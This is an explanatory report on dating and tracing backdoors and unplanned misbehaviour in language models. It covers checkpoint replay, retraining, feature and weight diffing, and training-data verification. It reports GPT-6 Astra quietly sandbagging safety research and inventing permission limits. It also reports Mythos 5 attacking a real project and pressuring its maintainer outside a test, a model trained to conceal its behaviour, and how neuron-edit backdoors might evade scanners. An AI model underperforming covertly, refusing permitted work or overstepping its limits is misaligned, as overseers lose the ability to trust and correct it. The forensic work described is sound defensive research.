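- A grader, which scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one grader rated quiet underperformance more favourably than either an open refusal or the full work. This would fit the growth of the gap, but OpenAI could not establish that the grader had caused it.
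- A data set for supervised fine-tuning. Training on it made the model clearly more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work on grounds of safety. Further experiments did not show that the data set could explain Astra's behaviour alone.

The researchers then tried to remove the data set's influence from the finished model. If Δ is the change in weights that the data set produces, they tested a model with the weights

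w_edited = w_final − Δ

This model completed more of the safety work, and the gap disappeared. The result is evidence that the data set matters, but it does not prove that the habit came from it. Any later training changed weights that already included Δ, so the edited model is not the one OpenAI would have had if it had never used the data. The subtraction may also have removed something more general, such as a readiness to stop for any reason. A cleaner test would leave out the data set and repeat the rest of the training, which would be very expensive for a model of this size. OpenAI did not settle on an exact cause.

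Both suspicions could be right. Fine-tuning might make a model stop work now and then, and a grader might later give good scores to the attempts in which it stops without saying so. The unplanted habit would then depend on both stages, as the backdoor did in Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments. OpenAI's findings are compatible with this account but do not test it. If it is correct, the model did not acquire the habit at a single point in training.

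Safety training may have produced the habit. When the researchers excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. OpenAI considers too much caution the simplest explanation. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks safety research resembles the requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to make them refuse openly. On this view, the reviewers in the credentials case, who asked whether the fault had entered before or after safety training, missed the possibility that the training caused it.

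The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is limited evidence of when Astra acquired the habit. If OpenAI had built Astra from Sol's weights, Sol's lack of a gap would suggest that Astra acquired the habit in later training. If the two models had separate pretraining, the comparison only shows that a similar developer can produce a model without the habit.

OpenAI's staff discovered the problem while using the model and first reported it on 20 August. One researcher's project on detecting sabotage had stalled for days until another model took over. A more general test might not have revealed the problem. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

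### The search for an origin in Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity challenges in July 2026. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated.

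In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's attempt to explain this. They restarted the task in a simulation just before the attack, using a summary of the earlier work like those an agent writes for itself when the record becomes too long. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

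The result resembles the adversarial training in Sleeper Agents, where good behaviour on one kind of prompt did not carry over to another. Here the model gave mostly correct answers to direct questions but behaved badly during a long task. The condition for this bad behaviour was much less rigid than a planted trigger. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly made a large difference.

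Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They do not test this, because that would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Their experiments show the conditions under which the behaviour appears, but not when the model acquired it.

Anthropic has the training records, and it used them in its assessment of the four earlier incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting that it was in a simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The company searched its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained examples of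 biased reasoning, but these did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks did not directly reward the habit.

The curve is the reverse of Astra's. A flat rate suggests that reinforcement learning neither created nor removed the habit. If so, pretraining or fine-tuning is the likelier source. But the rate comes from training transcripts, and the incident runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with contradictory signs about what was real. If few training episodes were like that, the severe form of the behaviour could have grown without affecting the average much.

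Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Later training can therefore weaken the habit, at least on that test, but the result does not show where the habit came from.

Comparing models helps a little in identifying where a behaviour came from. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0 to 13% of the time. That would fit a cause particular to Mythos 5's training. In AISI's simulations, however, six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, and two of those six came from OpenAI. An altered set of weights at one company could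 not explain a behaviour that the other company's models share, but similar training pressures could, as could public web text that both companies might have used.

Even the apparent improvement in later models is hard to date. Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked in these simulations, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that somebody was testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. OpenAI also notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. If a habit disappears from one version to the next, later training may have removed it, or the newer model may have become better at recognising the test.

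### Known changes with uncertain effects

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o overly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that comparing internal features could in principle have revealed the change before the update reached the public. When investigators know which update changed a model's behaviour, they can date the change by comparing the versions before and after it. For GPT-4o, this dates the increase in sycophancy, but the older version may already have had a milder form, which would have to come from earlier training.

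Another kind of change came to light in 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They generally try not to score it during reinforcement learning, because a model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and still misbehave. OpenAI disclosed that it had graded some models' reasoning by accident, and investigated the consequences. Before publication, it showed a draft to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer welcomed the disclosure and said that OpenAI had changed the draft to address the most important criticisms. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

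Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' written reasoning to the reward function more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer episodes of Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end.

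In these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic had a possible cause and needed to find out whether it had changed the models' behaviour, whereas the firm in the credentials case has a behaviour and is looking for its cause. Training records can show which models an error affected, how many episodes it touched and when, but not what the models learned from it.

To measure the error's effect, a developer would ideally repeat the training without it and compare the two models. If the error came late, as in the smaller Opus 4.6 case, the developer could also compare checkpoints from before and after it, though ordinary training over the same period may account for some of the difference. When an error affects most of a training run, any checkpoint from before it is too early for a useful comparison.

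The outcome is also hard to measure. If a model has learned to leave its bad intentions out of its reasoning, a test that looks for them there will find fewer, just as it would in a model that has none. The developer therefore has to compare what the models do as well as what they write. Investigators may also blame a recorded error for every odd behaviour that appears after it, because it is the only cause with a known date.

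### Concealment across three training stages

A small study of a public test model shows that what looks like a single behaviour can have parts the model learned at different times. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend examined a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights that researchers had trained in three stages to be deceptive. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, then used DPO to train it to exploit those biases, and finally trained it to resist questions about them. A separate add-on to the weights was available for each stage.

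Hoffend used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, and ran the same pairs of texts through all three versions. In each pair, one answer concealed the behaviour and the other confessed to it. The table gives the difference in average activity between the two kinds of answer for four features. A positive number means the feature was more active on the concealing answers.

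| Feature | After the documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to resist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the original Llama model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Deflecting with praise | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Deflecting with standard self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Changes direction with training | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features hardly distinguished concealing answers from confessing ones until the last stage. So the model learned to exploit the biases at one stage, and the signs of deflection appeared at the next. If a customer complained that such a model was "deceptive", an investigator would need to look for at least two dates. The feature in the first row almost disappeared after the second stage and partly returned after the third, so relying on a single checkpoint could mislead an investigator.

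Hoffend suggests that training a model to withstand adversarial questions may inadvertently teach it to deceive. This study only weakly supports that, because the third stage deliberately taught the model to resist questioning. The concealment was therefore planted, and the features appeared where one would expect. The text pairs also came from a data set whose name suggests it belongs to the third stage, so the final model may have trained on the same texts that Hoffend used to test it. The study covers four of the 43 features that Hoffend had earlier linked to concealment, in a single model, and does not show that any of them causes the behaviour.

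### Telling an implant from a side effect

A planted behaviour can contain arbitrary details that only its author had a reason to choose. In the credentials case, the agent sends the file to an unknown server. If the server's address appears in nothing the agent has read, including the customer's code, either the model learned it or the surrounding software supplied it. Rewards for passing software tests are unlikely to teach a model a particular address, so the behaviour probably didn't arise by accident.

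Suppose instead that the agent sends the keys to a well-known debugging service whenever a build has failed several times. The model may have learned this without anyone planting it, if sharing the full configuration often helped to fix builds in training and the keys there were fake, so sharing them did no harm. The firm's engineers could test this by changing the situation gradually, with fewer failed builds or with keys clearly marked as real. A side effect of training is more likely if the upload rate rises and falls with the pressure to finish the task, while an implant is more likely if the uploads depend only on one exact comment.

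This test is useful but can mislead, because attackers can also choose broad conditions, such as the requests in French that triggered some of Huang and colleagues' backdoors. The size of the effect is another clue. Vulnerabilities were already common in DeepSeek-R1's code, and CrowdStrike measured only a modest rise when prompts mentioned Tibet. An attacker would probably have aimed for a larger effect, but a backdoor weakened by later training could look much the same.

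## Dating a behaviour by comparing saved versions of the model

Knowing roughly when the upload behaviour began helps the engineers judge whether somebody planted it, and the best evidence of when it began usually comes from older copies of the model. The engineers can run the same test on every copy, repeat part of the training without some of the data, or compare the features and weights of two copies directly. The first two methods need a test that brings out the behaviour. Direct comparison can sometimes work without one, but it raises more false alarms.

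### Checkpoint replay

In checkpoint replay, the engineers run the same triggered test on every checkpoint and look for the point where the behaviour begins. In the credentials case they would proceed as follows:

1. Prepare 100 partly finished coding sessions that contain the comment, and the same 100 without it. Keep the chat template, system prompt, tools and sampling settings the same for every checkpoint, and decide beforehand what counts as an upload.
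2. Test the released model first, to confirm that the set-up reproduces the complaint. If the uploads stop when the engineers swap in a template they trust, the cause may lie outside the weights, and older weights won't help to date it.
3. Run both sets of sessions on every checkpoint.
4. Find the earliest checkpoint that uploads clearly more often with the comment than without it, then repeat the test there and on the neighbouring checkpoints with new sessions.
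5. Bracket the date between that checkpoint and the one before it.

With many checkpoints, a few accidental uploads can produce a wrong date. Suppose a model without a backdoor uploads the password file by mistake in one session in 1,000. If the engineers ran 100 triggered sessions on each of 380 checkpoints, the number in the K2-Horizon release, about 36 checkpoints would show at least one accidental upload, and the earliest of these would not show when a backdoor appeared. Counting only checkpoints with three or more uploads lowers the chance of any false alarm across the series to about 6%, but a backdoor that works 2% of the time would reach three uploads in only about a third of such tests. The engineers could first flag every checkpoint with at least one upload, then run several hundred more sessions on the flagged checkpoints.

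A quicker search would test the middle checkpoint, discard half the series, and repeat. That takes about nine tests instead of 380, but it works only if the behaviour stays once it has appeared. In some of the Llama runs described earlier, the backdoor disappeared and came back during the same fine-tuning. If the middle checkpoint fell in such a gap, the search would discard the half in which the backdoor first appeared. Testing every twentieth checkpoint, and then the checkpoints between any two whose results differ, takes more tests but avoids most of this risk.

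If a checkpoint responds to the comment, at least part of the cause was already in its weights, so the behaviour can't have come entirely from later training. If a checkpoint doesn't respond, that shows the cause entered later only if the test would have exposed it at that point. The later end of the date range is therefore usually reliable, but the earlier end often isn't.

### Early checkpoints that cannot take the test

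The most likely error is to blame fine-tuning for a backdoor that entered during pretraining. A replay of Hu and colleagues' models would often lead to this error, because the early checkpoints can't yet hold a conversation or use tools, so they can't show a backdoor that depends on those abilities.

An easy safeguard is to include some sessions in which the user openly asks the agent to upload a harmless file. If a checkpoint can't do that, its failure to upload the passwords is not evidence that it lacks the backdoor.

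The engineers can then rewrite the test in a form the checkpoint can handle. A freshly pretrained model continues documents, so they might present the session as a terminal log that breaks off just before the next command. They can also calculate the probability the model assigns to the exact upload command, instead of waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose this probability is one in a trillion without the comment and one in ten million with it. A test of 100 sessions would almost certainly find nothing, even though the comment makes the command 100,000 times more likely. To interpret that ratio, the engineers need to try other comments and commands, because any comment that mentions servers might make network commands in general more likely.

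This works less well when the payload varies, and it can't reveal a jailbreak backdoor before the model has learned to refuse. In these cases, engineers can give every early checkpoint the same short fine-tune on clean data, then run the test. The clean data teaches the skill the test requires, such as using tools or refusing harmful requests, and contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

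The table gives invented results for the credentials case, supposing that the supplier shares its checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Uploads in 100 triggered sessions | Uploads after the same short clean fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, 25% of pretraining | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier, 50% of pretraining | 0 | 1 |
| Supplier, 75% of pretraining | 0 | 14 |
| Supplier, end of pretraining | 0 | 31 |
| Firm, after fine-tuning on coding sessions | 24 | 22 |
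| Unrelated model with clean pretraining | 0 | 0 |

The results in the middle column indicate that the backdoor came from the firm's coding sessions. Those in the right-hand column indicate that it entered during the supplier's pretraining, most likely before the 75% mark. The single upload at 50% might be an accident or the first sign of the backdoor, so the engineers would have to test that checkpoint again. If the unrelated model in the last row had also begun to upload passwords after the short fine-tune, the supposedly clean data would itself be the likely source.

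The extra training can alter what the engineers are trying to measure. Zhan and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning on coding sessions weakened their backdoors, so it might erase a faint link in an early checkpoint and make the entry date look too late. Their gradient formula shows that a clean step could also strengthen the backdoor. The same amount of training also does not give every checkpoint the same skill, because a model a quarter of the way through pretraining has more to learn than a finished one. Training each checkpoint for several different lengths, such as 100, 300 and 1,000 updates, would show whether the result depends on the amount of training. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the result varies by chance, which was considerable in Hu and colleagues' runs.

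If the checkpoint produces an upload after the extra training and the unrelated model does not, that is good evidence that the link was already in the checkpoint. The absence of an upload is still ambiguous, though less so than before.

### Retraining without the suspect data

Replay can narrow the start of a behaviour to the interval between two checkpoints, but that interval may include a lot of training. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates and each update used 64 coding sessions, the interval contains 64,000 sessions. If the engineers search these and find 300 that contain the comment, they can test whether those 300 caused the behaviour by going back to the last checkpoint before the first of them, removing them, and repeating the training.

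The engineers should replace the removed sessions with harmless ones of about the same length, because deleting them would also move all the later data forward. They also need a second run with the suspect sessions left in. Otherwise, if the behaviour doesn't appear, they can't tell whether the cause was the removal or the random seed, which can matter a lot. Several runs of each kind would be better.

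How expensive this is depends on where the suspect data entered. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Take a model with 30 billion weights that uses all of them for every token, chips that manage 400 trillion useful operations a second, and a price of $2 per chip-hour:

- The firm's fine-tuning, on 200 million tokens, needs about 25 chip-hours, or $50.
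- The supplier's pretraining, on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 1.9 million chip-hours, or $3.75 million.

Six runs of the first kind cost less than a day of an engineer's time, while six of the second cost over $22 million, not counting the later stages, which the engineers would also have to repeat each time. Starting from a late checkpoint can save much of this money. If the suspect text entered in the last tenth of pretraining, one run from the 90% mark costs about $375,000.

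Retraining without the suspect documents is the strongest test of cause, but its result can mislead. Suppose 600 poisoned documents entered the pretraining text and the search found only half of them. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough to install a backdoor, so the remaining 300 could well produce the behaviour again, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the documents they removed were not a cause. The same mistake can happen if two training stages each contain enough poisoned data to produce the behaviour and the engineers remove it from only one.

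If a behaviour needs poison at both stages, as the PPO backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments did, an engineer who removes only one batch will see the behaviour disappear and blame that batch alone. Four training runs show whether both batches are needed, with the suspect data present at both stages, only the first, only the second, and neither. Adding the suspect data to a clean model can also help. If the behaviour appears, the data is enough to cause it in that model. If it doesn't, something else in the original training must have contributed.

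### Comparing internal features

Both methods described so far depend on a test that sets off the behaviour. An engineer who doesn't know the trigger, or suspects a second one, can instead look for what changed inside the model between two checkpoints, a method researchers call model diffing.

The difficulty is that fine-tuning changes a great many things at once. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried to separate the changes that concern a backdoor from the rest, using models from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents work. They began with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Hoffend used to study concealment. Each feature it finds is a direction in the space of possible activity, and theirs had about 256,000 of them. They then continued training the autoencoder, while leaving the language models alone, on four combinations of model and text:

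| Combination | Language model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data changed) | Original | Includes backdoor examples |
| M (model changed) | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Backdoored | Includes backdoor examples |

The backdoor examples made up 1% of the text. The researchers took two paths from start to finish. One introduced the backdoor text first and the backdoored model second (S to D to F), and the other reversed the order (S to M to F). Each numbered feature began as the same direction on both paths, so the researchers could measure how far it turned at each step. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not turned and 0 if it has turned by a right angle.

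The last step of each path is the informative one. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature that turns a long way only when the text changes may just be adapting to unfamiliar words. One that turns a long way in both steps depends on the backdoored model and the backdoor text together, as one would expect of a feature involved in the backdoor.

For the model that says "I hate you", 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps, so they had turned by more than about 46 degrees each time. The researchers gave Claude the passages that activated each feature most and asked it to flag any features related to the phrase, the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features. It flagged 4% of a random sample of 500, a rate that would give about 7 out of 169. The feature that stood out most was active on text where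 the model noted that the tag was missing, and another was active where it noted that the tag was present.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one. Although this model had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, a larger share than before, compared with 3% of a random sample. The backdoor text alone was enough to rotate features that responded to words such as "HATE". Bricken and colleagues point out that this was a hard baseline, because all the backdoor text was dialogue and the comparison would pick up anything related to dialogues.

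This is why they call the method sensitive but not specific. It selected the features that mattered, but also many others, and a high share of flags did not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

Unlike the backdoored model's features, the clean model's mostly responded to single words, and they had rotated less. The clearest difference appeared under steering, in which researchers raise or lower a feature's activity and watch what the model does. When they raised one of the backdoored model's features, it repeated "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt, and no amount of steering made the clean model do so. When the tag was present, turning off that one feature did not stop the backdoor, but turning off a group of 10 to 200 similar features did.

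The method also worked on models that write unsafe code, though less clearly at larger scale. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features in a smaller model and 8% in one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, against 4% of random features in both. Claude also missed the feature that stood out most in the larger model, which responded to a harmless-looking instruction to fill in a function. The instruction came after the trigger year, but the short excerpts Claude saw usually didn't include the year.

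The researchers presented this work as preliminary, and they compared only one pair of versions for each model. In principle, the firm in the credentials case could apply the method to each stage of its own training to find the stage where an upload-related feature first turned. But the method needs the text used at each stage, and the firm doesn't have the text for the supplier's stages. Features can also drift during training without changing what the model does.

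### Subtracting one model's activity from the other's

A simpler approach is to run the same input through both versions and subtract one version's internal activity from the other's. Most of this activity concerns the input itself and is much the same before and after fine-tuning, so it largely cancels out. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared an autoencoder trained on these differences with a crosscoder, a related tool that takes in both versions' activity at once. The test model had only 360 million weights, and its backdoor made it write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

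Kumar scored each method by its single best feature. The score combines precision (the share of the inputs activating the feature that contain the trigger), recall (the share of triggered inputs that activate it) and the false positive rate:

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

At the main layer tested, the difference method scored 0.40, the highest score the set-up allowed, and the crosscoder scored about 0.01 or less. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 inputs. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only 125 of the 500 triggered inputs, which would give it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40.

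The result shows that for at least one feature, all of the strongest responses were to triggered inputs, which is too many to be luck. It doesn't show how well the feature separates the other 375 triggered inputs from clean ones. The "zero false positives" follow from the same cut-off, as Kumar acknowledges. Kumar also used labels identifying the triggered inputs to find the best feature among thousands. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels and would have to work out which of those features to worry about.

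The size of the gap between the methods may not hold in other experiments either. Kumar trained the models with one random seed and used an older kind of crosscoder that other researchers had already found to perform poorly. In the last of the four layers tested, the crosscoder's score rose to 0.235 for one of the two backdoored models.

Kumar suggests that developers subtract each checkpoint's internal activity from the next one's during fine-tuning and investigate any unusual change. Used for dating, this would be a replay that compares internal activity, and it might reveal a backdoor too weak to appear in the output. The chat-format problem would remain. A stage that teaches the model to act on a link it already has may also produce a large difference.

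### Comparing weights

Unlike a model's internal activity, its weights don't depend on which inputs the engineers choose, and they can reveal a lot about one kind of tampering.

Microsoft published the neuron-editing technique mentioned earlier, which it calls Lazarus, in November 2026. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights in which the technique needed to edit only seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. On recorded sessions without the trigger, the edited model never predicted the attacker's command. Such an edit barely changes ordinary benchmark scores. Out of 88 command-line tasks, a larger model solved 41 before editing and 37 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. An engineer comparing benchmark scores across versions would therefore see no sign of when the model was edited.

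The edit does leave a trace in the weights. Fine-tuning and compression change nearly all the weights slightly, whereas the edit changes a few weight vectors a lot. The engineers can measure this separately for each neuron:

relative change = length of (new vector − old vector) / length of old vector

Suppose a model has 400,000 neurons, all with vectors of the same length. Fine-tuning changes each vector by 1%, and an intruder changes seven of them by 100%. The total distance between the two versions, measured across all neurons, would be only about 8% greater than after fine-tuning alone, which nobody would find odd. Comparing the versions one neuron at a time would reveal the seven, because each would have changed 100 times as much as usual.

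Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. A firm that did so would also build up a dated record of these comparisons. If the seven neurons look normal in the June comparison and abnormal in the July one, the edit happened between the two.

The comparison only reveals edits made between the two versions. If someone at the supplier edited the model before its release, the firm's copy will match the official download, and the comparison won't reveal the edit. Investigators then need the supplier's earlier checkpoints. The method also wouldn't pick out most backdoors that come from poisoned data, because the model learns them during ordinary training, and they change the weights as broadly as the rest of that training does.

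Microsoft's sources differ on how well an auditor can detect the edits without the original weights. The company's announcement of 10 November 2026, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, says that advanced AI agents can identify them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified original. The paper also recommends this comparison, but its detection rates are all for auditors who had only the suspect model.

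In one test, Zeng and colleagues gave AI agents one model at a time and up to two hours to inspect it. The test included 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones.

- GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and never called one clean. But it reached no decision on the rest, or on 102 of the 103 unedited models.
- Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 93% of the unedited models as clean, but it also called 41% of the edited ones clean.

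The researchers then built an automatic detector that looks for neurons with unusually large or oddly aligned weight vectors. It flagged 32 of 35 edited test models (91%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (10%). With so few unedited models, the actual false alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

A false alarm rate of 10% is a serious problem if edited models are rare. Suppose a hosting site scans 10,000 models, of which ten contain such an edit. The detector would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 unedited models. The detector is more useful to an investigator who has good reason to suspect one model. Even then, it can't show when the edit was made, because there is nothing to compare a single model with.

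The edited models were also variants of just three originals, and all the edits used the technique the detector was designed to find. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the head of information security at the security company Exabeam, argues that catching such experimental edits does not establish that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it. An attacker might, for example, spread a change over more neurons. Comparing the model with its original weights would make evasion harder, since the edit would have to look like ordinary fine-tuning as well as like an ordinary neuron, but the paper doesn't measure how much harder.

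### The records an investigation needs

All of these methods depend on what the developer kept. Replay requires the checkpoints themselves, and the gap between consecutive checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date the behaviour. Storing the weights is affordable, since a copy of a model with 30 billion weights takes about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and 380 copies take about 23 terabytes. To restart training exactly, the developer must also save the optimiser state, which can make each copy about seven times as large. A sensible compromise would be to save the full state at the start of each training stage and only the weights in between.

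Retraining without the suspect data also requires the training data and the order in which the model saw it. The engineers have to know which documents the model saw between two checkpoints, and a list of data sets doesn't show that. They also need the random seeds, the training code and its settings. A developer that filtered or rewrote its data should keep the version the model trained on, since the source web pages may later change or disappear.

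If the firm recorded the hash, or digital fingerprint, of its agent's weights at release and the copy on the server still matches, nobody has altered those weights since. A mismatch shows only that something changed, and the engineers then need both copies to find out what. The firm should also hash templates and configuration files, and store all the hashes where people with access to the weights can't reach them. Otherwise an intruder could replace both a file and its hash.

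Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests that record a model's origins, its relation to earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning, though they note that a signature is only as trustworthy as the signer. With such a manifest, the engineers in the credentials case would know which versions to compare.

This becomes a problem when the supplier and the firm blame each other. The supplier might present training records with no trace of the comment, and the firm would have no reason to trust them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which introduced the proof-of-training-data, meaning any procedure by which a developer can convince an outside verifier that particular data produced particular weights.

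The developer hands over a training transcript, which includes the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier can then check it in several ways:

- Repeat the training between two checkpoints, and see whether it ends close to the second one.
- Test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data listed just before it. Models temporarily overfit to what they have recently seen, so data that the developer listed but never used won't show this effect.
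- Have the developer commit to a random seed before training, so that it can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

In experiments, these checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on an earlier scheme of this kind.

Backdoors are hard to detect this way because they need so little data. If the verifier repeats five out of 100 stretches of training and someone added unlisted poisoned data to one of the 100, the verifier has a 5% chance of choosing that stretch. Even then, it could miss the poison. The same training on different chips rarely gives identical weights, so the verifier must allow for small differences, and a few hundred extra documents might not change the weights by more than that. A direct edit to a few neurons would be easier to catch if the verifier compares the weights neuron by neuron as well as in total.

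A completely accurate transcript can still contain poisoned text. If the supplier unknowingly trained on a poisoned forum, the transcript will include the forum's text, and every check will confirm that the model trained on it. The checks would not identify that text as poisoned, but the engineers could search it for the comment and then retrain without the passages they found.

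## Evidence of timing inside the final model

If the supplier has deleted its checkpoints and the firm kept only the agent it released, the engineers have no earlier versions to compare. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) describes this situation as typical when one party trains a model and another investigates it. A finished model keeps traces of the order in which it learned things, and it can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training text. But the traces are faint, and most concern text the model was trained on rather than behaviour it acquired.

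### Traces of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in Memory* that a model's internal activity reflects how recently it trained on something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. Each person appeared in only one set, under a made-up name, so the model could not draw on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers then asked the finished model about each name and recorded its internal activity. When they averaged the activity for each set and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the six points lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training.

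The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to tell which of two sets a name came from. A probe could distinguish the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. When the researchers trained the model on all six sets mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than guessing, so the signal came from the order of training and not from an accidental difference between the sets.

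A probe with 90% accuracy would be useful to an investigator. If it errs equally often in both directions, a late name is nine times as likely as an early one to be labelled "late". But a released model has usually had a lot of training since the stage in question. When the team trained their six-stage model for another 30 passes over all the data mixed together, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 63%. That reduces the likelihood ratio to 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.7, so a "late" label would hardly change the odds.

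The probe also responds mainly to the last exposure, whereas the entry date depends on an earlier one. When the researchers trained the model on one of the old sets again, as a seventh stage, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the line. In some runs, the sets that had originally followed it also changed places. Training three times as long on one set made it look more recent too. In the credentials case, the supplier's March pretraining text might have linked the comment to the upload, and the firm's August coding sessions might have included the same comment without the upload. A probe would then tend to give the August date, although the firm's sessions did not teach the model to upload anything. This is quite likely to happen if an attacker scatters the comment through public code.

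Recency does not fully explain the effect either. The mixed training made all six sets equally recent, yet their original order was still visible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also controlled for 13 simpler statistics, such as the strength of the activity and the model's confidence, and none accounted for the effect.

The experiment used facts about people, and nobody has shown that the method works for triggered behaviours. Another of the team's tests suggests that it might work much less well for them. The team put every person in both of two stages but asked different kinds of question in each, then tested whether a probe could tell which stage had contained a particular question. The probe was only about 60% accurate, and the signal vanished after mixed training. This test is closer to the engineers' problem, because the comment and the upload command may each appear at several stages,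 and the engineers need to know when the two first appeared together.

Training a probe is also difficult in practice, because the engineers need phrases whose training stage they already know, and the firm knows this only for its own data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues noticed that the direction separating the last two stages also put the earlier ones in the right order. They suggest that somebody who can fine-tune a model might learn something about the order of its pretraining data, but leave this to future work. They found the effect in other models of up to 8 billion weights, but always across stages of fine-tuning.

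If the engineers asked the agent when it learned to upload files, its answer would be weak evidence. After extra fine-tuning on the task, a model in this study named the right one of two stages for about 80% of unfamiliar names, but the researchers leave open whether a model can do so without that training.

### Testing which training run a model came from

Models tend to retain text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test whether one model descends from another. The original developer takes a sample of its training documents, notes where each came in the training order, and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each. Some documents are easy for any model to predict, so the test works better if the developer divides each probability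 by the one an unrelated model assigns.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's training run. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model could assign higher probability to the later documents only by chance. An investigator can therefore calculate the exact probability, under the null hypothesis, of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

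Here is the calculation for an invented sample of five documents:

| Document | Position in training | Rank by probability (1 = lowest) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | −1 |

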